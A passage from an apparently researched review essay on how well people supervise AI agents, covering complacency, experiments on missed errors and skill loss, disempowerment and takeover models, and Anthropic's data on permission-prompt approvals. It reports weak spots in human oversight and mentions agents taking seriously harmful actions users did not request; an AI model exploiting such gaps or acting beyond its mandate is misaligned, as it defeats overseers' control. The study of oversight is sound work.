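| Much better agent, no checking | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 5 |

For a fixed number of actions, people miss more errors with a better agent if the share they miss rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the second row, the error rate is five times lower, but people miss 70% of errors instead of 10%, seven times the share. With that error rate, they would miss fewer errors than before as long as they caught more than half of them.

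The harm from weaker supervision is limited, because people cannot miss more than all of the errors. Suppose the original system had a 10% error rate. If people used to catch 90% of its errors, the share they miss can rise at most tenfold, so a new agent with an error rate below 1% does better than the original even if nobody checks it. If they used to catch only 30%, an error rate below 7% is enough. The danger is therefore greatest where supervision used to be good and the new agent is only moderately better.

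The number of errors also depends on how many actions an agent takes, and firms give more work to agents that perform well. If an agent's error rate falls to a fifth of what it was but it takes five times as many actions, it makes as many errors as before. If people would otherwise have done the extra work, though, a fair comparison must subtract the errors they would have made.

A rise in missed errors can be worth accepting, depending on why detection fell. Suppose a check costs 50 cents and catches 90% of the errors it examines. Checking all 1,000 of the original agent's actions costs $500. If the shop checks a random third of the better agent's actions, it pays $167 and catches 30% of the errors, so it saves $333 but misses four more errors than before. The shop saves money overall if each missed error costs less than about $83, although above about $28 it would be cheaper still to check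 all of the better agent's actions. If detection fell because clerks open all 1,000 cases and skim them, the shop still pays the full $500 and gets nothing in return for the extra errors.

All of these comparisons involve a change in capability, so isolating the effect of autonomy means keeping the agent the same. In this example, the better agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 refunds. If a bored clerk must approve each refund and catches 30% of the errors, 14 get through. If the agent instead pays refunds itself, the clerk can spend the evening checking the 200 riskiest, which contain half the errors. Catching 90% of those leaves 11 errors, provided the shop can recover money it has already paid. Autonomy reduces the harm here because the clerk concentrates on the refunds most likely to be wrong. If nobody checked the refunds, all 20 errors would get through.

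### Fewer junior posts now, fewer supervisors later

The detection rate also depends on who is available to supervise. In 1983 Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Today's equivalent of those operators is a senior lawyer or programmer who learned the work before agents could do it. If firms hire fewer beginners because agents do the beginners' tasks, that displacement will weaken later oversight, because fewer people will have learned the work.

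A shortage of senior staff is easy to overlook because it appears years after firms cut junior hiring. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members, training takes 10 years, and 50 newly qualified people replace the 50 seniors who retire each year. If firms halve their junior intake today, the number of seniors stays the same for a decade, because people already in training continue to qualify. It then falls by 25 a year, to 750 after 20 years and 500 after 30. Anyone recruited after the shortage is noticed would need another 10 years to qualify. If people learn mainly by doing the task, junior posts that consist of approving an agent's work may not train them to fill the gap.

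Overreliance can also cause displacement. If a reviewer never rejects anything, a manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether the agent is excellent or the reviewer is careless. The reviewer looks unnecessary in either case, so the manager may remove the reviewer and give the agent more autonomy. A shortage of qualified reviewers would also push firms to reduce review and give agents more autonomy.

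MIT describes an economic model with a similar loop across a whole community. People who get good answers from AI agents put less effort into the learning that maintains the community's shared knowledge. In the model, moderately accurate AI can still be a net benefit, but very accurate AI leaves people worse off, and shared knowledge has a tipping point. Because the harm comes from the AI's accuracy, limiting its autonomy would not necessarily help.

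Several things could keep the loss of junior jobs from weakening supervision later. A shortage of supervisors should raise their pay and give firms a reason to train more, although a firm that pays for training may lose the trainee to a competitor. Simulators could replace some of the lost practice. Agents might also improve so quickly that the profession needs fewer supervisors by the time a shortage would have appeared. It is still plausible that losing junior jobs would weaken supervision, but how much depends on how fast agents improve compared with how long people take to train.

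### From workplaces to whole societies

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, extends the argument from individual supervisors to collective decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

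Moon and Boudreaux track the number of decisive coalitions, how power is spread among them, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They identify three ways people can lose influence. In *disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If the five-member committee shrinks to three, two people can decide. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems become members. If AIs take two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is entirely human. If they take a third, the two remaining people can decide nothing without an AI's vote, while the AIs can outvote them. In *agenda control*, all the voters are still human, but an AI chooses their options, for example by cutting 40 job applicants to a shortlist of three. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three because people never see what the AI left out.

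The model has an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. This is the formal basis for the claim that erosion could pass a point of no return, but the mathematics alone does not show that the end state is irreversible. A human dictator would fit the same definition, and dictators can lose power. Boudreaux gives additional reasons in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): AIs in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These conjectures are reasonable, but they are not results of the model. The model's end state also does not show how close any real institution is to it, or that institutions are moving towards it.

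Applying the model also requires deciding who really takes part in a decision. If an agent needs a clerk's approval to issue refunds, the clerk belongs to every decisive coalition for refunds, even if the clerk approves every one without reading it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions, which would guarantee that a person is present but not that oversight is effective. Boudreaux's suggested warning signs come closer to measuring effective oversight: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. However, people also override recommendations less often when the recommendations improve, so a drop in overrides doesn't necessarily mean that oversight has weakened.

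Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Position*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they rely on people to work, create and take part. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that reliance weakens, and people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. The paper calls this process *gradual disempowerment* and argues that it could become permanent and even threaten human survival.

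*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, objects that some people who lose their wages will keep power because they own the capital that earns the income. It argues that extreme inequality of power among humans is more likely, unless the AI systems are misaligned. It also argues that people could benefit from handing decisions to a well-aligned AI, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the original argument replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to stop something like an arms race between the groups they represent, but admits uncertainty.

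Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out opposition, political conflict and changes of course. This criticism is fair, but it probably applies better to job loss than to overreliance. People who lose their jobs know it and can organise, while those who approve errors without noticing them have no such grievance. If they have also lost the skill to recognise the errors, even plenty of time to respond may not help them.

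## Controlled experiments on catching errors and keeping skills

Researchers can test these worries by giving similar people different kinds of help and comparing the results. Some experiments measure whether people catch a system's errors while using it, and others measure what people can do alone after the system is taken away.

### Degrees of automation before AI agents

The most direct comparisons of more and less automation come from older systems, in fields such as aviation and process control. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation at a later stage, or more of it at the same stage, counted as a higher degree. For each experiment, the analysis measured how closely the ranking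 of conditions by degree of automation matched their ranking by people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

People performed better with more automation while it worked (an average correlation of 0.51). When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, people who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34). Their situation awareness was also lower (−0.29).

The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the refund shop, the system would go from showing the clerk that a purchase is 40 days old to recommending that the clerk refuse the refund, though the clerk makes the decision in both cases. If the result applies to AI agents, people may supervise them much less well even while the agents still need human approval to act.

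The pattern may not apply to skilled workers, however. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students, and they see little sign of the pattern in those four. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened when people had to take over, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator had better situation awareness when more of their procedures were automatic. A handful of experiments can easily miss a real effect, so these results do not show that experts are immune, but they do make the average from student experiments a poor guide to skilled work.

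These experiments also don't fully separate autonomy from capability, because a machine that recommends actions has a capability that one that only displays data lacks.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly tested how people supervise an AI agent. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, which edited the program without asking first. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, and could not hand in the program until it passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

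Each participant received correct code on two tasks. On two others, the code had an obvious defect that made it fail the checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed every check. The researchers varied the order between participants.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with results (39%). They readily noticed the obvious defects, but the comparison is a little unfair because they couldn't finish those tasks without passing the checks.

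People who missed a silent defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only one person in 12 fixed this, but average confidence was 4.08.

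In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required checks, so most of the failures were not due to a complete lack of checking. The table shows how each attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual defect | 5 |
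| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A billing task shows why generic checks fail. The program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider what could go wrong in this program. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which delegated the judgement they needed to supervise it.

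Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, so programming knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with agents.

It was also hard to tell from the outside who was supervising well. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily reward the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

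Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had missed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking almost one point more thorough on average for the defect they fixed. People may know when they have checked less carefully than usual even if they don't know they have missed something.

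Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their tests were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If feedback explains the rest, ordinary reviewers are at a disadvantage, because they often never learn about the errors they missed.

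An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

These detection rates may not match those in real work. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But the stakes were low, and one participant said they would have checked a high-stakes task more carefully. Five more minutes of checking is easier to justify for a company's billing software than for a program that someone will use once. Some of the missed defects might therefore not count as overreliance outside the laboratory.

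The agent's autonomy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people check less carefully when an agent has more autonomy. It does give a rough estimate of how much the final human review helped. Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. Although the review was poor, removing it would have let all 71 through, an increase of about 65%.

### Advice that is wrong

Supervising an agent often means judging an answer that it has already proposed. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) with more than 420 people recruited online and not chosen for expertise. The questions came from nine existing collections and tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deception. On the main test questions, the OpenAI model GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time.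 When people answered without help, the majority answer to each question was right 50% of the time.

For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

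Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance. However, the AI's wrong suggestions did not lower people's accuracy on average. Many of the questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who might have missed them anyway. The researchers found better evidence of overreliance in individual answers, where participants tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

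The experiment also allows a rough test of autonomy, because the researchers can compare a person who makes the final choice with the same model answering alone. On the low-confidence questions, where human help should have been most valuable, the model alone scored 37.7%. Letting a person make the final choice added 0.6 percentage points, less than one question out of the 122 in the test. Specialists might have added much more, but a person without the relevant knowledge provided almost no safeguard.

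Xu and colleagues tested several versions of one possible solution, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and asks a person when it isn't. The best version raised overall accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, and the sample was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that asks for approval only when its confidence is low could therefore miss many of the cases that need a person. Asking based on how much damage an action could do avoids this particular problem.

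### What to compare when the AI is taken away

People often perform worse when they lose a useful tool, but this doesn't mean that the tool has damaged their skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates this immediate drop from the lasting effect of having practised with the tool.

Suppose a clerk who has spent several weeks checking refunds with an AI's help finds 90% of the bad ones with the AI and 60% without it. Removing the AI lowers the clerk's detection rate by 30 percentage points. A similar clerk who spent the same weeks checking refunds by hand finds 70%, so practising with the AI left the first clerk 10 points behind. But if a third clerk who didn't practise at all finds 55%, the AI-assisted practice still taught the first clerk something. To show that the first clerk had lost skill, researchers would also need to know how well that clerk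 did before the AI arrived.

Trattner recommends testing AI users on new cases after a delay and comparing them with both people who practised without AI and people who did not practise. The main experiments on AI and skill compare AI users with people who practised without it, but do not include a group that did not practise. They can show that people learned less with AI than they would have by working alone, but they provide much weaker evidence that people lost skills they already had.

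### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these projects, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments lasting about 13 to 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading-comprehension questions. Some had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5, while the control group worked without AI throughout. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three questions.

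The table shows the results for those three questions. The effect size is the difference in the share solved, divided by the typical spread in people's scores.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
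| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving stronger participants in the control group. In the second version, the researchers screened participants with a test taken before anyone had AI, and exclusion rates were about equal. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

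Performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second version, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. The two kinds of user had similar scores before the experiment, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers might already have been less willing to make an effort.

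Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but participants lost nothing by skipping, because their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Some might have skipped because they were annoyed at losing free help. An employee who can't skip a difficult case might behave differently, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day.

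### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a skill closer to supervision. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used, including questions about finding errors in code.

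The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74. This is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 17% and Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on the error-finding questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may have been how they learned.

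In return, the AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by six patterns of use. Four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their errors scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest.

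The people who delegated everything did not score lowest, which suggests that the amount of work handed over is not all that matters. However, the groups are too small to establish much, and participants chose their own approach. Shen and Tamkin predict that coding agents will harm learning more than chat assistants do, because users don't even have to think about how to phrase each question, but their experiment did not include an agent.

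In their first trial, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Other online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may have the same problem.

### The same AI with different rules

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a school in Turkey over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*,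 another group practised with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

During practice, students' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did only about as well as students who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

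The researchers decided who got which tool, so this is better evidence than a comparison between people who happened to ask for hints and those who happened to ask for answers. It suggests that changing what an AI may do for someone can reduce the loss of learning, even if the model stays the same. However, the tools differed in more than their permissions, because the teachers' input also gave GPT Tutor better material. Neither tool acted on its own, so the experiment is about how much of the work an AI does for a person, not whether it needs approval to act.

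In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) kept the quality of help more strictly constant. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five logical rules. Everyone worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and finally alone again. The session took a median of 56 minutes.

In the middle period, 42 people had no AI. The others could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, and its answer was always correct. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points determined bonus pay. A request cost 0.1 points in the low-cost group and 0.18 points in the high-cost group. People in the low-cost group asked for help an average of 6.7 times, compared with 3.3 times in the high-cost group.

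All three groups got better at the puzzles. Between the first and last periods, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.32 in the low-cost group. This is weak evidence that easy help slows learning, because the difference between the no-AI and low-cost groups isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and accuracy in the last period was about the same in all three groups. The low-cost group did take longer, at 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

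About 40% of those who could use the AI never did, which would dilute any effect of having access to it. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. An extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher predicted accuracy at the end. This link barely met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and it might exist because people who enjoy puzzles both persist longer and learn faster.

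### Results that show no loss

Some experiments have found no harm to skill. Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. Trattner reports that the help improved their performance at the time, but the researchers detected no loss of skill and no lasting benefit afterwards. A small experiment can miss a modest effect, so failing to detect a loss doesn't show there was none.

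AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. Scores rose by 17% among people who received help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% among those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

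Together with the results for GPT Tutor, this makes it hard to defend a general claim that AI use destroys skill. The harm appears most consistently when people can get a finished answer and then have to do similar work alone. The risk is relevant to AI agents because they are designed to provide finished work, though a person might still learn by studying what the agent did. People may not take the time to do that, particularly if their employer rewards speed.

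### Longer periods and experienced workers

Most of these experiments tested people within about an hour of first using the AI, which is too soon to show much about careers. In one of two longer studies that Trattner describes, Rani and colleagues followed people for four weeks as they used an AI to discuss whether claims were true. Participants' accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI to show whether it would have fallen anyway.

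Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. They estimate that students who adopted AI got higher marks on homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate depends on correctly accounting for other differences between earlier and later adopters.

The experiments also provide more evidence about learners, including junior workers still acquiring their skills, than about experienced workers such as Bainbridge's plant operators. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were new to Trio, even if they had written Python for years, and Liu and colleagues tested arithmetic and reading. Evidence on experts comes mainly from observational studies, such as a before-and-after comparison of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

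### Separating autonomy from capability

None of the experiments with current AI described here compares a group in which an agent may act alone with a group in which the same agent must wait for approval. Wu and colleagues vary the price of help, Bastani and colleagues the kind of help, and Dissanayake and colleagues the quality of the agent's work. Xu and colleagues come closest by comparing a model's own answers with those of people who saw its suggestions, but answering a test question has no consequences that anyone must prevent or undo.

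A better experiment would give every participant the same agent and the same tasks. One group might approve every action, another might approve only actions that could do serious damage, and a third might see only the finished result. Researchers would count the errors that got through in each group and the minutes people spent supervising, and test everyone without the agent some weeks later. The error counts would show whether autonomy increased the harm from overreliance, and the later test would show whether it affected skill. Supervision time would give a rough measure of how much human work each arrangement removed.

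Such an experiment would be expensive if the agent were as reliable as companies want their agents to be. To distinguish a 40% detection rate from a 30% one with reasonable certainty, each group would need to face about 350 errors. If the agent made a mistake in 1% of its actions, that would mean 35,000 actions per group. Planting more errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, lowers the cost but also gives people more reason to stay alert. Long periods without errors are therefore the hardest conditions to recreate in a laboratory, though they are the most likely to produce complacency.

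## Observations of people supervising deployed systems

In ordinary use, people often supervise AI systems for long stretches in which the systems make few errors, and AI companies keep records of this. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but because the errors weren't planted, nobody knows how many there were to catch.

### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed study of this kind is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file) from software that other companies had built on its models, but could examine these only one at a time. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Anthropic's model, Claude, classified it.

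People usually leave Claude Code to work alone only briefly. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the period. Only the longest turns changed much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. That is plausible, but the rise may also have been smooth because users take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

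People also manually approved actions less often as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

In the other companies' software, Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but had almost never missed it. True involvement is therefore probably lower, unless customers' own later reviews make up the difference.

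Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, so coding jobs strongly affect the average. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that handles refunds.

### Complacency or better monitoring

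The changes in how experienced users supervise Claude Code may mean that they have become complacent, or that they have switched from approving each action to monitoring the system and intervening when needed, without paying less attention. Anthropic favours the second explanation, citing the rise in interruptions. It has a commercial interest in that explanation, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

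Interruptions are a weak measure of vigilance. Users who switch off approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they should interrupt more even if they pay the same attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

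The comparison is also between different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Later data lend some support to the monitoring reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude also rated how well each user understood the task. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. When a session ran into trouble, 15% of experts still ended with a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 4% of novices.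 The people who leave more to the agent therefore seem to be those best able to direct it.

However, Claude rated expertise partly on how precisely people gave directions and what they asked it to verify, so good supervision was part of the definition of expertise. Passing tests is also an incomplete measure of success, given the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

People who monitor a system attentively can still step in too late if they wait for something to look wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the gap before it became visible was typically 67% of the run. In a 45-minute run, that would mean an error after about 8 minutes that surfaced half an hour later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting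 the error before the failure, so a careful reader might have caught it sooner. These were research systems, mostly answering questions, and a language model annotated the runs, so the proportions may differ for products in daily use.

Deciding between the two readings requires measuring how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10 of 100 turns, and two users each interrupt 9 turns. The first user stops 8 bad turns and 1 good one, while the second stops 1 bad turn and interrupts 8 good ones out of impatience. Both have an interruption rate of 9%, but the first catches 80% of the bad turns and the second catches 10%.

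Anthropic could estimate the share of errors users catch by having independent reviewers find errors in a sample of finished sessions, then checking whether the user stopped or corrected each one in time. It would need to follow the same people as they gained experience, on similar tasks and with the same model. After users stopped approving each action, the share they caught would hold steady or rise if they were monitoring better, and fall if they were complacent. Assigning approval settings at random would also show whether the setting itself affected the share caught.

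### What approval rates reveal

People who still approve actions one by one almost always say yes. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

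A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9%. Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. The difference between how often people reject plans and commands must be partly because a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command, but it also suggests that people's attention depends on what they are asked to judge.

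Anthropic tested vigilance more directly with 1,053 paid testers, in the experiment where detection fell as sessions grew longer. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Without human approval, all 1,053 commands would have gone through instead of 910, an increase of about 16%. By this measure, removing approval does little harm because testers refused so few of the commands. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so an agent that needs no human approval can still be better supervised than one that does.

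The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with files they cared about. Anthropic was also arguing for the automated check, which it was about to turn on by default.

The company's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the company does not say how often each kind of session was flagged. If sessions with the automated check were flagged three times as often, serious harm would be more common among them overall. Users also chose their own settings, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

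### The same model with more or less freedom

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 comes closer to separating autonomy from capability. Claude rated, from 1 to 5, how much people left to the AI's judgement in each conversation. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from their using the products for different things.

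A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human instruction. Better models explain only part of this difference. Among conversations that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product and the habits that go with it can therefore change how far people automate a task, even when the models are similar. The report does not show whether the blog posts written with less human input contained more errors, or whether anyone lost work as a result.

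Anthropic also found that people stayed more involved in higher-paid work. Compared with tasks from the lowest-paid third of occupations, tasks from the highest-paid third had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each. The company sees this as a sign that AI complements these workers more than it displaces them. That may be right, but a long exchange can also replace several hours of a colleague's work, which the transcript would not show.

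Businesses that build their own agents tend to limit the agents' autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its survey analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the agents with available figures, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a closed environment with strict automatic checks.

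The teams usually limited autonomy because they couldn't make the agents reliable enough, or couldn't tell whether they were. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork may get no feedback until a claim is lost or a patient's treatment is delayed. Accordingly, 74% of respondents to a question on evaluation said people checked the agent's output, though those people may not have read all of it or read it carefully.

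Even so, 72% of practitioners said they had built their agents partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. Firms evidently expect agents to save labour while people still supervise them closely. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and models have improved a great deal since the survey. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as lasting estimates of how common each practice is.

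### Reliance on advice in private life

People can over-rely on an AI system that isn't an agent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of overreliance and related harms. They looked for the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs about reality, or that the person would hand over to the AI moral judgements or actions that ought to express their own values. In one common pattern, the AI wrote complete messages to a romantic partner, and the user appeared to send them unchanged.

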